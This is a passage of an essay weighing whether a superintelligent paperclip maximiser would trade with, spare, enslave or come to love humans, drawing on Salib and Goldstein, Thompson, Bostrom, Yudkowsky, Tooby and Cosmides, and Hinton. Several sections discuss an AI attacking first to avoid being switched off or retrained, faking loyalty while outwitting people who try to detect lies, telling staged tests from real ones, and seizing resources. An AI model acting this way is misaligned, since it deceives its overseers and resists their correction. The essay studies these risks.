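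All of this takes time and skill, so an AI that could not yet do it would have good reason to keep people until it could. An AI that was unsure whether its copies had missed something might keep some people for longer. But a sample would be enough for that, so it would not need to keep eight billion people with their cities and fields.

### When trade would protect people

The worked example also shows when the objection holds. An AI that expects to run for only 1,000 hours should trade, because it will stop running before the gains from an attack make up for the losses. It should also trade if the person is hard to replace. If the person made a part that the AI could not make, and buying it gained the AI 6 paperclips an hour, trading would yield more paperclips than attacking, however long the AI ran.

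The risk of losing a fight can also deter an AI from attacking people. Suppose people fight back, and an AI that loses never makes another paperclip. Taking yields 13 paperclips an hour if the AI wins, while trading reliably yields 8.5. An attack can therefore be worthwhile only if the AI's chance of winning is above 8.5/13, or about 65 per cent. An AI about as powerful as people would trade. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about war. If a war would destroy a fifth of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each can expect to end up with 40 per cent on average. Both do better under any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 per cent.

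A popular objection to such hopes is that people do not trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing we want, and that we could take it if they did. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) disputes this explanation. A comment on *Comparative Advantage and AI* argues that when two groups do not trade, it is usually because they cannot coordinate, not because one is more powerful. Mosquitoes cannot make agreements, and if they could, we would make some with them. People can make agreements, so the ant comparison is a poor guide to how an AI would deal with them. But the same discussion notes that we may soon be able to kill every mosquito, and might do so even if we could trade with them.

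### Contracts and rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, think that current law pushes people and AIs towards conflict. The company that makes an AI owns it, and will want to switch it off or retrain it if it shares only some of the company's goals. The AI can foresee this, so it has reason to attack first, and people who foresee that have reason to attack before it does. In their model, a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets a payoff of 5,000 and the opponent gets nothing. If both attack, each gets only 1,000. Both would be better off if they left each other alone, but neither can trust the other to do so.

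Their remedy is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. In the model, each side then gains 3 from every exchange, and after 1,667 exchanges it has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking. They think a bare right not to be switched off would work less well. People have a reason to continue trade that they profit from, but such a right benefits the AI at people's expense, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient.

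The model's result depends on what an attack is worth. It treats victory as a single gain, which the repeated gains from trade eventually exceed. In the example of the wires, the AI keeps using what it has taken, so trade yields more at first but taking yields more in the long run. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails if human labour stops being valuable to the AI. An AI that is short of computer chips can still keep people, because people do not need chips to live. One that is short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". The scheme also fails if the AI is powerful enough to win with almost no losses.

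Even in the favourable case, peace is not certain. Both sides do best if both trade, but a side that expects an attack does best to attack. Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to trade. An AI might also use its earnings to become so powerful that it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would therefore give AIs no right to improve or copy themselves, and would allow an AI's other rights to be withdrawn if it used its wealth to become more dangerous.

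Evidence from human conflicts suggests that commerce can reduce violence between groups. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither group in these cases could replace the other with machines.

Other recent proposals also rely on the law. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could give advanced AIs an incentive to cooperate. *Against Coercion* would give an AI ownership of the computing resources it needs and of its own weights, the numbers set during its training. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) would allow society to confine or destroy a dangerous AI, but only after a fair procedure, in the hope that AIs would accept a system whose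 decisions they could predict. It concedes that the scheme depends on AIs agreeing to limits on their freedom. An AI that no court could confine would have little reason to agree.

### Whether patience makes an AI safer

In the example of the wires, a patient AI is more dangerous than an impatient one. The economist Thompson (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, using the example of a paperclip maximiser that needs zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, the AI buys the zinc. If they cannot, but can move to a rival AI's territory, a patient AI takes only part of their zinc so that they will stay.

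Even if people can neither punish the AI nor leave, it can choose between robbing them and taxing them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seizing everything brings in 100 tonnes of zinc this year but only 10 in each later year, because people who expect to lose everything have little reason to work. Taxing them brings in 40 tonnes every year. The AI should tax them if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to choose taxation, and warns that attempts to make AIs safer by giving them short-term goals could backfire.

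The two examples lead to different conclusions because they are based on different assumptions about who does the work. Thompson's AI depends on people to produce the zinc, so it harms itself when it robs them. If it could run the mines with its own machines and get 60 tonnes a year, it would seize everything, however patient it was. Patience protects people only when the AI gets more from their resources with their help than without it.

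Thompson also finds a way for people to bargain with an AI that has only one chance to rob them. They can make barely enough zinc for their own needs, so there is little to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays in advance. This works if the AI is willing to wait for the zinc, but it wouldn't work if the AI wanted the land they live on.

Bostrom's warning about a "sinister turn" applies to all these arrangements. He accepts that people might set up a situation in which an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi does best by promoting human welfare, but he sees "a danger in relying on instrumental values as a guarantor of safe conduct" in machines that could become extremely powerful. In the wires example, the person would no longer be safe in the long run if better weapons raised the AI's chance of winning a fight from 50 to 90 per cent.

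An AI that made promise-keeping a final goal and let people verify the change would keep its word even then, but it would no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser.

### What other powerful minds might think

An AI that could easily defeat people might still worry about its reputation, because it might one day meet other powerful minds, from Earth or elsewhere, and want to trade with them. Killing its makers as soon as it could would make it look like a dangerous partner, while sparing them when it had nothing to fear from them would show restraint in a way that is hard to fake. A commenter on Caplan's post imagined a society of AIs with its own Interpol, which would track down dangerous members. A paperclip maximiser in that society might cooperate, because this would give it the best chance of joining in the colonisation of space and making paperclips there.

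Another reader said that humans have no Interpol to protect squirrels, cockroaches or bacteria. Someone answered that laws do protect dogs, cats and horses, but those laws exist largely because many people care about the animals. People who eat factory-farmed chicken still find business partners easily. Reputation would protect people only if some of the other minds cared about them, or took the AI's treatment of them as a sign of how it would treat an equal. Thompson reports a different argument, which the economist Joshua Gans made in 2018. Gans suggested that a paperclip maximiser might not seize everything, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it might not be able to control.

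*Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims more broadly that complex systems tend to settle into cooperation. It draws on the biologist Michael Levin, who describes the body as a collective in which cells, tissues and organs all pursue goals and work together. On this account, a cancer cell has lost its connection to the collective and looks after only itself. The essay grants that a paperclip maximiser is logically possible but regards it as a failure of the same kind. It argues that a mind able to foresee all the consequences of its actions would see that it was about to destroy the systems it depended on.

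The comparison with cancer fits an AI that depends on people as a tumour depends on its host. A tumour that kills the body dies with it, but the AI in the earlier example loses only 2 wires an hour, which it can make itself. Cooperation between a body's cells also doesn't protect what the body eats. A fox's cells work together very well, for example, but the fox still kills hens. The essay's author would reconsider if experiments showed that more intelligent AIs betray one another more often. Even if more intelligent AIs cooperated more with one another, they might not cooperate with someone much weaker.

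The essay gives two further reasons for an AI to keep people. The first is that intelligent life seems to be extremely rare in the universe, so destroying it would be like burning the only library. The second is that really new ideas may require a person and an AI working together, since a person has a body, a limited life and something to lose. But a paperclip maximiser would value what people know only if it helped to make more paperclips, and it could copy that knowledge before killing them. It would also have no need for people as partners if AIs developed whatever they now lack for original thought, a possibility the essay leaves open.

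### The small cost of sparing one planet

An AI might spare people even if they weren't useful, provided that doing so used almost none of its resources. Earth catches less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost no energy. It might also find space a better place to work and leave Earth altogether.

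In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky compares Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77.18 out of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault will not send you $77.18 just because he can afford it. A paperclip maximiser would be harder to persuade than a billionaire, because every paperclip counts as much to it as the first, and any gift means fewer paperclips. People could offer to trade for the light, but they would have to use it to produce something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it.

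Keeping people alive would also hinder the AI more at the start. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that even an indifferent AI would have a reason to kill people, because living things contain a great deal of energy. Earth's matter and energy are a tiny part of what the AI could eventually reach, but they are the first it can reach, and it needs them to build everything else.

Earth receives so little of the Sun's energy that an AI that cared about people even slightly would have reason to leave them their sunlight. It would only need to value their survival at a billionth of everything it could get from the Sun's energy. People would then survive because the AI cared about them, not because they were useful.

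Doubt about its own situation might also persuade an AI to leave Earth its sunlight. In a footnote, Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence may think it quite likely that it lives in a computer simulation run by another superintelligence, and that its best course may depend on what kind of simulation it expects to be in. It might suspect a test of how it treats weaker beings. If whoever ran the test would reward mercy by doubling the AI's total number of paperclips, sparing Earth's sunlight would be worthwhile as long as the chance of being in such a test was greater than about one in 2.2 billion.

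The possibility of being in a simulation would give an AI reason to spare people only if it expected a greater reward for mercy than for anything else. Someone running a simulation might instead want to see how fast an AI can turn a planet into paperclips, and reward speed. Even an AI that expected mercy to be rewarded would have no reason to go on sparing people once it was convinced that nobody was testing it.

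### Being kept and being treated well

Some goals might seem to require people. *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, by Yudkowsky and Soares on the *If Anyone Builds It* website, describes the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber's hope that an AI which preferred to make things as simple as possible would come to love humans, because humans are so good at simplifying. Yudkowsky and Soares see the same reasoning in the AI company xAI's plan to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, and would therefore value people because they produce truths and are interesting.

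The same reasoning applies to a less charming goal, symmetry. An AI that loved symmetry would not need to keep people, even though human bodies are symmetrical and people make a lot of wheels. It could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, or replace their workshops with better wheel factories. Even if it had an odd preference that ranked human bodies very highly, it would do better to clone the most symmetrical person alive and store the clones using as few resources as possible.

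In remarks that a reader quoted under Caplan's post, Schmidhuber expected very intelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another, as humans are mostly interested in other humans. He took comfort that people have not wiped out the ants, which he said still weigh about as much as all of humanity. This amounts to hoping that AIs will overlook us, and it gives them no reason to keep us.

People keep huge numbers of chickens because they have no cheaper way to get eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that factory farms put many of them in terrible conditions because that was the cheapest way to get the most eggs. Farmers also bred birds that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago, and others with breasts so large that they cannot walk. The pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about the chickens themselves. An animal's usefulness also may not last. Several companies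 are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed, there will be far fewer cows.

An AI that needed people's work might enslave them. Thompson accepts that a patient AI could become a "rational slave-owner", which would feed its slaves and avoid torturing them to the extent that hunger and torture reduced their output. It would have no reason to spare them suffering that didn't affect their output, and it might breed them for the work.

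In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many owners love their pets and look after them well, but they also decide where the animals live, what they eat and whether they breed. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their choices without having to answer to them, even if that person never uses it. On his view, people whom an AI kept as pets would suffer a serious loss of freedom even if it treated them kindly. They could be safe and healthy but would still have to worry about displeasing it.

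A paperclip maximiser would treat people less well than the computers Minsky imagined keeping us as pets, because it would have no fondness for us. If it kept an engineer to repair its machines, it would house and feed the engineer only as well as the repairs required, and only until it found a way to make them with fewer resources.

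## Whether a useful companion would come to be valued for its own sake

People start many relationships because they need something. Two students might share a flat to save on rent, and thirty years later, when the rent no longer matters, one might fly across the world to visit the other in hospital. If an AI kept an engineer to repair its machines and talked with the engineer every evening, it might likewise come to value the engineer for their own sake. The engineer would then be safe even after the AI found a more efficient way to do the repairs.

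A paperclip maximiser that came to value company for its own sake would no longer be a pure paperclip maximiser, because it would sometimes give up paperclips to have company. The question is whether an AI that at first valued people only as a means would change in this way.

### How people came to want friends

Biologists have two standard explanations of why animals help one another. Genes for helping relatives can spread because relatives carry copies of the same genes. Helping someone unrelated can also benefit the helper if the favour is returned, as long as the helper notices who fails to return favours and stops helping them. In *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the *Read the Sequences* website, Yudkowsky suggests how sympathy could have grown out of both. A mother who smiles when her child smiles and winces when it winces will help it in many situations, without needing a separate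 instinct for each. The same response would then have worked for helping allies and for building a reputation as a good one. Vampire bats do each other one kind of favour, donating blood, whereas someone who winces when a friend winces will do many kinds and will also try not to make the friend angry.

Returning favours explains trade better than it explains friendship. In *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*, the evolutionary psychologists Tooby and Cosmides (1996) point out that people take it as a bad sign when a friend insists on repaying a favour at once, and feel awkward about buying a friend's car. They start from the common complaint that banks lend only to people who don't need the money. Someone desperate for a loan is also a poor credit risk. Our ancestors faced the same problem with help. A hunter with a broken leg needed food from others more than a healthy hunter did, but was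 less likely to repay them. If people had helped only where they expected a good return, they would often have deserted one another when help mattered most.

Not all trouble has this effect. Holding out a branch to a drowning man takes a moment and restores him completely, whereas nursing someone through months of dangerous illness takes a lot of work and may fail. In the harder cases, people are more likely to get help if they are difficult to replace. Suppose one neighbour brings you a lot of meat, as several others could, and another brings less but is the only person who can find water in the dry season. If both fall ill, you will do more to save the one who finds water. Tooby and Cosmides therefore expected people to want recognition as individuals, to cultivate skills that nobody around them has, and to feel jealous when a newcomer has the same skills. They knew of no experiments on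 these traits, so their account was a hypothesis to explain familiar behaviour.

It also helps to have a friend who stays even when they gain nothing by it. Such attachments can reinforce themselves. If you matter greatly to someone, that person will take risks to keep you alive, which makes them valuable to you and gives you a reason to protect them in turn. Tooby and Cosmides call this runaway friendship, and think an oath could be enough to start it in the right conditions.

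The desire for company has its own circuitry in the brain. Animals in groups are safer from predators, use less energy, and can raise young and look for food together, so a feeling that drove a stray animal back to its group would have helped it survive. Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found such a mechanism in mice. They housed female mice alone for up to five days and then reunited them with former cagemates. The longer the mice had been alone, the more time they spent interacting, and an hour of company made up for five days without it. One group of neurons in the hypothalamus, a brain region that also regulates hunger and thirst, was active during isolation, and its activity dropped on reunion. When the researchers used light to switch these neurons on in mice that already had company, the mice sought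 more contact. The mice also avoided a chamber where the neurons were switched on, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant.

People seem to value company for its own sake, even though it is also useful to them. *Neurobiology of Loneliness, Isolation, and Loss*, a review, describes an experiment in which a short period of isolation led to midbrain activity like that of people who had fasted. Company is still associated with better health, though hardly anyone sees friends for that reason. *Beyond clinical risk* reports an analysis of 148 studies in which people with stronger social relationships had a 50 per cent higher likelihood of survival.

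People want friends because friends were useful to their ancestors, but they value friends for their own sake. Natural selection turned a useful habit into a final goal over many generations, without any early human deciding to make the change. It could not let people accurately predict how useful each friend would be, but a liking for friends worked well enough. If an AI comes to value a companion for its own sake, either it will have decided to, or the process that produced it will have given it that goal, as evolution did for us.

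### An ally for as long as it pays

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether the only safe way to build AIs is to treat them well so that they treat us well in return. He answered by distinguishing alliance from loyalty. Whatever your final goal is, it makes sense to get along with other people as long as they have something you want or could hurt you. A mind that wanted to build a 200-foot cheesecake would work this out, and so would one that ultimately wanted to exterminate humanity. An AI of roughly human ability that lived and traded among people would therefore have reason to be a good ally, and people could learn little about what it wanted from its good behaviour. In *Sympathetic Minds*, Yudkowsky expects that people could even make treaties with aliens who had no sympathy at all, and that the aliens might keep them for fear of reprisal but would never grieve for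 us.

Human friends stick together even when it is not to their advantage, and Yudkowsky gives two likely reasons why evolution favoured this. Fortunes changed unpredictably, so people who dropped their friends too readily would have lost some who later became useful. People are also imperfect liars, so others could often tell a loyal friend from a fair-weather one, and preferred the loyal one.

Yudkowsky concludes that any sufficiently intelligent mind living among rough equals will form alliances, but that intelligence alone will not make it stay loyal once loyalty stops being useful. Programmers would have to design that loyalty, or the AI would have to evolve among others who could partly detect its real intentions. People would need this loyalty from an AI that had become much stronger than they were.

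### What a planner would gain from loyalty

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the engineer falls ill once a year and a machine makes 20,000 fewer paperclips if it nurses the engineer. If the engineer recovers, the later repairs will add 100,000 paperclips. The chance of recovery is 50 per cent in half of the years and 10 per cent in the other half. The table shows the expected gain in paperclips for three machines.

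| What the machine does | 50% chance of recovery | 10% chance of recovery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons anyone who becomes a burden | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Works out the odds each time | 30,000 | 0 | 15,000 |
| Always stays | 30,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |

The loyal machine does better than the fickle one, which is how loyalty could spread among creatures that are bad at working out odds. But the machine that calculates does better than either, because it stays with people only while that produces more paperclips, and so avoids the loss of 10,000 paperclips that the loyal machine would suffer by staying. If it knows its forecasts are poor, it can adopt a rule of giving up on people only when the case for doing so is very clear.

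Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about curiosity in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the *If Anyone Builds It* website. A machine that does not enjoy finding things out can still make unexpected discoveries, because it can estimate what a piece of information is worth. The usual measure, which Bostrom gives in a footnote, is how much better a result the agent can expect if it decides with the information rather than without it.

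For example, a maximiser might notice an odd patch of soil. Digging would take time worth 10 paperclips, and in the past one in fifty such patches has contained scrap metal worth 1,000. Digging therefore yields metal worth 20 paperclips on average, so the machine digs, without any sense of wonder. It could also learn which oddities are worth investigating, and learn this much faster than evolution did. Human curiosity is sometimes a poor guide. Yudkowsky and Soares note that people were long satisfied with the story that Thor throws lightning bolts, and that many students find the mathematics of real lightning dull.

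Calculation can also replace boredom as a reason to try new things. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake but cannot know in advance which kind is tastiest. Given a billion galaxies, it might use up one over a million years to try every plausible kind. It would then turn the rest into the best kind it had found and eat that until the end of time, knowing that a person would be bored but not caring.

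They say the same story could be told about friendship. A machine that already works out when to help an ally would not do so any better by becoming fond of it, just as chess players do not defend their pawns better by growing attached to them. Offering the machine this fondness would be like offering you a pill that made you feel delighted whenever you opened a car door. Opening car doors is useful, but the pill would not make you any better at buying groceries, and you might spend the afternoon opening and closing the door.

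Yudkowsky argues in *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* that a competent agent will pursue something as a means almost as well as an agent that wants it for its own sake. Any such agent is already constantly working out how to do one thing on the way to another without interfering with a third. As with curiosity, though, a mind that is still learning may do better if it simply likes the thing, as our ancestors did.

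### Understanding people without feeling for them

People often grow fond of others by getting to know them, but Yudkowsky thinks this depends on how human brains work, so a machine might understand the engineer well without coming to sympathise. A brain is too complicated to figure out from scratch, so we predict other people by using our own brains as a model and imagining ourselves in their place. He calls this empathy, and he uses "sympathy" to mean hurting when you see the other person hurt. Because brains were already capable of empathy, evolution needed only a small change to produce sympathy.

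An AI could run a separate model of the engineer, using methods quite unlike those of its own mind, without ever having to put itself in the engineer's place. Yudkowsky compares the way such a mind sees people to the way you might see a useful machine with levers, something like a saw. Some levers make it produce coins, others might make it fire a bullet, and you have to pull them in the right order. You would study the levers closely, but you would not grow fond of the saw. A paperclip maximiser that still depended on people might smile whenever it made paperclips, to manipulate anyone who considered it a friend.

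This argument shows that a mind could understand people without sympathising with them, but not that every AI would be like that. Yudkowsky is imagining a machine that keeps its models of other minds separate from its own mind. A system that learned to predict people by imitating them might work differently.

### How a means could become an end

The machine that works out the odds makes more paperclips in the table partly because nobody else's behaviour depends on what kind of machine it is. Suppose people can see how a machine makes decisions, and they offer an extra 8,000 paperclips' worth of trade a year to one that always stands by its friends. The loyal machine now averages 18,000 a year and the calculating one still gets 15,000, so the calculating machine would make more paperclips if it became loyal.

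For the same reason, Bostrom's agent makes promise-keeping a final goal and lets others verify that it has. He adds that an agent might also change its goals to frustrate someone who cares what they are.

Bostrom mentions a stranger reason for changing goals in a footnote. Some agents would treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe will choose. If such an agent adopts the goal of helping those others, it gains evidence that they have adopted the goal of helping it. He notes that the agent could get the same result without changing its goals, by always acting as if it had the new one. A machine could likewise act as if it valued its human friends for their own sake, without actually doing so, if they could see only its actions.

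In these cases, the machine changes because it expects more paperclips as a result, so it has no reason to change more than its partners require. If they want it to keep contracts, it can adopt that goal without starting to enjoy anyone's conversation.

An AI might also acquire the desire for company without choosing to. People often confuse means with ends. A man who saves all his life for a comfortable retirement may retire and find that he cannot bear to spend the money. In another essay on *Read the Sequences*, Yudkowsky attributes this confusion partly to the ad hoc way the human mind keeps track of its goals.

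Training could have the same effect on an AI, because it rewards what a system does regardless of its reasons. If an AI scores well whenever it keeps a person's trust, a system that wants trust for its own sake may score as well as one that works out the benefits of trust every time. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that language models may get "some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values just like humans did". They also describe an imaginary AI with 200 strange preferences. One is for code that uses memory elegantly, an instinct that once served another goal and remained after the AI outgrew that goal.

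People came to value friendship for its own sake as well as for its usefulness, and this is the best reason to think that an AI trained among people might do the same. But the AI might come to want something that only resembles friendship. Drives can depend on narrow signals. Liu and colleagues found that mice need touch to satisfy their need for company. A system trained to keep people talking might likewise come to want long conversations or words of thanks, and it could get more of both from a simple program that thanked it continuously. *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly argues that we would be safe only if the AI enjoyed having people around more than it enjoyed whatever puppets it could build from the same atoms.

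Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI which began with a drive like curiosity might replace it with a more efficient calculation. But replacing the drive makes sense only if the AI regards it as a means to something else. An AI that had come to want company for its own sake would have a goal-preservation reason to keep that desire, since removing it would leave the AI with less company. They allow for this in a footnote, where they write that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that do not otherwise prefer the emotional way of doing things.

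### A slight kindness

As with Earth's sunlight, even a weak final concern for people might be enough to save them. Horses are an encouraging example. Cars and tractors took over most of their work, and *But why would the AI kill us?* accepts that the remaining horses are around because some people like them. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks it plausible that AIs will be at least somewhat kind in this way. He points out that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources protecting the weaker creatures that already exist.

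People also spend far more than a millionth of their resources on raising weaker creatures for food. A slight concern decides the outcome only if no stronger motive conflicts with it. An AI that valued people's survival at a millionth of everything it could obtain would spare them if that used up half a millionth, but not if leaving Earth alone in the first years delayed all its later projects and lost it two millionths.

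The concern also has to be for the right thing. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that creatures that shared some of our desires but lacked a crucial one would probably still cause a catastrophe once they could get exactly what they wanted and leave us out of the decision. One of their examples is an AI with a drive a bit like conservationism. Such an AI might keep a small breeding population of humans and use the rest of the planet for something else.

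Competition would make slight kindness harder to sustain. If many AIs were fighting over resources, those that used none of them on people would grow a little faster, and over many generations of AIs building new AIs the kinder ones could disappear. An AI without serious rivals could stay kind without being outcompeted, and so could a group of AIs that were good at making and keeping agreements.

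### Whether loyalty could be faked, and whether it would last

As long as people are useful, an AI that is fond of them and an AI that merely needs them may behave in the same way. Tooby and Cosmides describe this problem among humans. In good times, a close friend and a casual partner may be hard to tell apart, and anyone can gain by passing for a close friend. The best evidence comes when you are in trouble and helping you requires a large sacrifice. The more a friend will give up to bring you a given benefit, the stronger the evidence of their commitment. Tooby and Cosmides suspect that some people in safe modern societies feel lonely, despite having many warm acquaintances, because nothing has ever happened to show them who would help them in a crisis.

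The invented machine can try to fake loyalty. Abandoning the engineer when the odds are bad earns it 15,000 paperclips a year, and it gets the extra 8,000 from trade whenever people believe it is loyal. Real loyalty earns 18,000. If the only penalty for being caught is losing that year's extra trade, faking earns more as long as people detect it less than 62.5 per cent of the time.

Humans evolved among other people who were practised at catching liars. A machine more intelligent than people might be much better at lying than they are at catching lies. The most telling test would give it a real chance to gain by betraying them when it was strong enough to succeed, but nobody could run that test safely. A staged version would work only if the machine could not tell it was staged. People would do better to examine its goals directly, as Bostrom's example of verified promises requires, if they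 had a reliable way to do so.

Real loyalty ought to last, because an AI of roughly human ability that wanted people to flourish for their own sake would have a reason to preserve that goal as it became far more intelligent. But a machine that is choosing a new goal to win people's trust can foresee a time when it will no longer need that trust. Permanent loyalty might then prevent it from making a planet's worth of paperclips, so it would prefer a loyalty that expired or had a condition it could later arrange to break. People would have to check the new goal very carefully for such limits.

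Making an AI's friendship depend on how people treat it has a related weakness. Yudkowsky considered an AI that would be friendly to humanity for ever, provided that people were kind to it while it was weak. He saw no reason why this should be easier to build than an AI that was friendly unconditionally. An AI that aimed to return people's kindness might also decide that giving humanity 1 per cent of the galaxy was enough, and take the rest for itself. Yudkowsky admitted that this would be "a decent payoff", but he hoped for more.

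### Building attachment in

If lasting loyalty has to come from design, designers could aim for it directly. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes giving an AI of about human ability the final goal of loving humanity before it improves itself into a superintelligence. This is meant to prevent what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a machine follows its instructions literally but not as they were intended, like the one that covers the world in pictures of smiles. Prinzing expects love to be a safer goal because the AI would keep studying what love is and requires, and would act on its improving understanding.

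Prinzing draws on psychological research into what people mean by "love". People consistently regard it as essential to love that each person is invested in the other's well-being for the other's own sake. When a description of a relationship leaves this out, they find it contradictory to say that the two people love each other. By this definition, a machine that looked after the engineer only to get repairs would not love the engineer, however well it behaved.

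Prinzing wants the AI to feel the kind of love that exists between close friends, and compassion for anyone in need. It would love everyone equally, without falling in love or becoming attached to one individual. If your friend Abe wants to see your friend Bea destitute, your love for Bea keeps you from helping him, and an AI that loved everyone would refuse such requests for the same reason. It also could not kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five others, because nobody who did that could plausibly claim to have loved the victim.

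Prinzing's proposal sets aside the problem that worries Yudkowsky most, which is how to get a concept like love into a machine, and assumes it has been solved. Further study would help only if the AI's goal was love itself and not a rough idea of love that it had picked up early on. If training had taught it that loving people means saying affectionate things to them, it would have reason to preserve the goal of saying them as it grew more intelligent.

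Prinzing sees an advantage in the AI being able to learn from the many examples of real loving relationships. But none of these is between a superintelligence and eight billion people whom it loves equally. Tooby and Cosmides argue that people have a limited number of places for friends, which they give to particular others, so human friendship is a loose guide to what universal love would be like.

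Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, suggested in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that developers give AI something like maternal instincts. He doubted that people could keep machines much more intelligent than themselves submissive. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He did not know how to build such instincts, but thought researchers should try to find out.

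Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, disagreed at the same conference and called for AI that preserves people's dignity and agency. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, was more sympathetic. He had long argued that engineers should build fixed objectives and guardrails into AI systems, and he named empathy and submission to humans as two of them.

Hinton's comparison fits well in one respect, because a mother's care does not depend on whether her baby is useful or could defend itself. But a baby controls little beyond getting fed and comforted when it cries, and its mother decides nearly everything else. Adults in that position would have some of the same complaints as the people Minsky imagined as pets. Prinzing's idea of love partly answers this because it includes respect, and a father who wants his daughter to flourish will sometimes step back and let her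 struggle. Developers would still have to find out whether they had made an AI that wanted people to flourish or had only taught it to talk as if it did.

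## The view that goals and intelligence develop together

Proposals such as Prinzing's and Hinton's treat a goal as something designers can choose and install. The paperclip maximiser depends on the same assumption, because it supposes that a brilliant planner would plan just as well if it were given paperclips to care about. Several critics reject this assumption. They think that evolution, training and competition all tie what a mind wants to what it can do, so real development is very unlikely to produce a genius that wants only paperclips. They mostly accept that such a mind could exist, and they don't claim that intelligence leads to kindness.

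### From "possible" to "likely"

Critics complain that defenders of the orthogonality thesis, when challenged, claim only that an AI with alien goals is possible, then go back to warning that AI will almost certainly have such goals. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument.

The Effective Altruism Forum post that made this charge partly blames the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated". On that reading, you could infer nothing about a machine's goals from its intelligence. In the author's poll of readers on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible in theory. The polls were too small, and their results too dependent on wording, to show how common the confusion is.

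People often argue that a superintelligence with a randomly chosen goal would almost certainly be a disaster, because only a tiny share of possible goals leave room for people. But nobody chooses an AI's goal at random. Nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet nearly every page in a library makes sense because people wrote it. The post suggests that AI could be similar, since almost all developers want an AI that people can live with. If that kind is about as easy to make as any other, most AIs will be of that kind. Defenders answer that developers can't yet steer training well enough to count on this. Arguments about which minds are possible can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how minds develop.

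### Living things start with values

Francis Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, gives the biological argument in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. A living thing must keep taking in food and repairing itself or it dies. A bacterium changes direction when it senses less and less food around it, whereas no direction is better or worse for a rolling ball. Some conditions were therefore good or bad for living things long before any of them could think.

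The evolutionary theorist Donald Campbell called the mechanisms that distinguish good conditions from bad "vicarious selectors", because they stand in for natural selection. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids a poison that might have killed it. Selectors that evolved later can prevent harm further in advance. Pain makes you pull your leg out of a thorn bush, while sight and imagination let you walk round it. On this account, perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve an animal's needs, rather than first producing a neutral picture of the world to which evolution then added a goal.

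Heylighen argues that any intelligence, not only an animal's, needs values to judge what is relevant. Without them it would face what AI researchers call the frame problem, the impossibility of examining everything that might matter. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences to consider. There is far more to consider in the real world. A maximiser that wanted to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to think about hurricanes, termites, software bugs and nesting birds, and about the side effects of dealing with each. If it replaced wooden beams with metal ones to stop the termites, it would then have to consider rust. Heylighen concludes that no computer could carry out a goal as broad as eliminating all obstacles.

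Chess also shows the weakness in this argument. Computers beat the best human players without examining every sequence of moves. They estimate how promising each position is and look further ahead only where it seems worthwhile, all to serve the single goal of winning. A paperclip maximiser could likewise learn which facts tend to matter for making paperclips. It would need some way to judge relevance, but that need not include concern for people. It also wouldn't have to remove every obstacle. The frame problem rules out a machine that always finds the best possible action, but LessWrong's definition requires a maximiser only to choose the best of the actions it has evaluated.

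Language models get their sense of relevance from people, because they learn to predict human writing, which reflects its writers' views about what is worth doing. Heylighen expects that a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would look into machinery and perhaps new materials. He puts the probability that it would suggest using human flesh at zero, except perhaps for a model trained on text about Bostrom's thought experiment.

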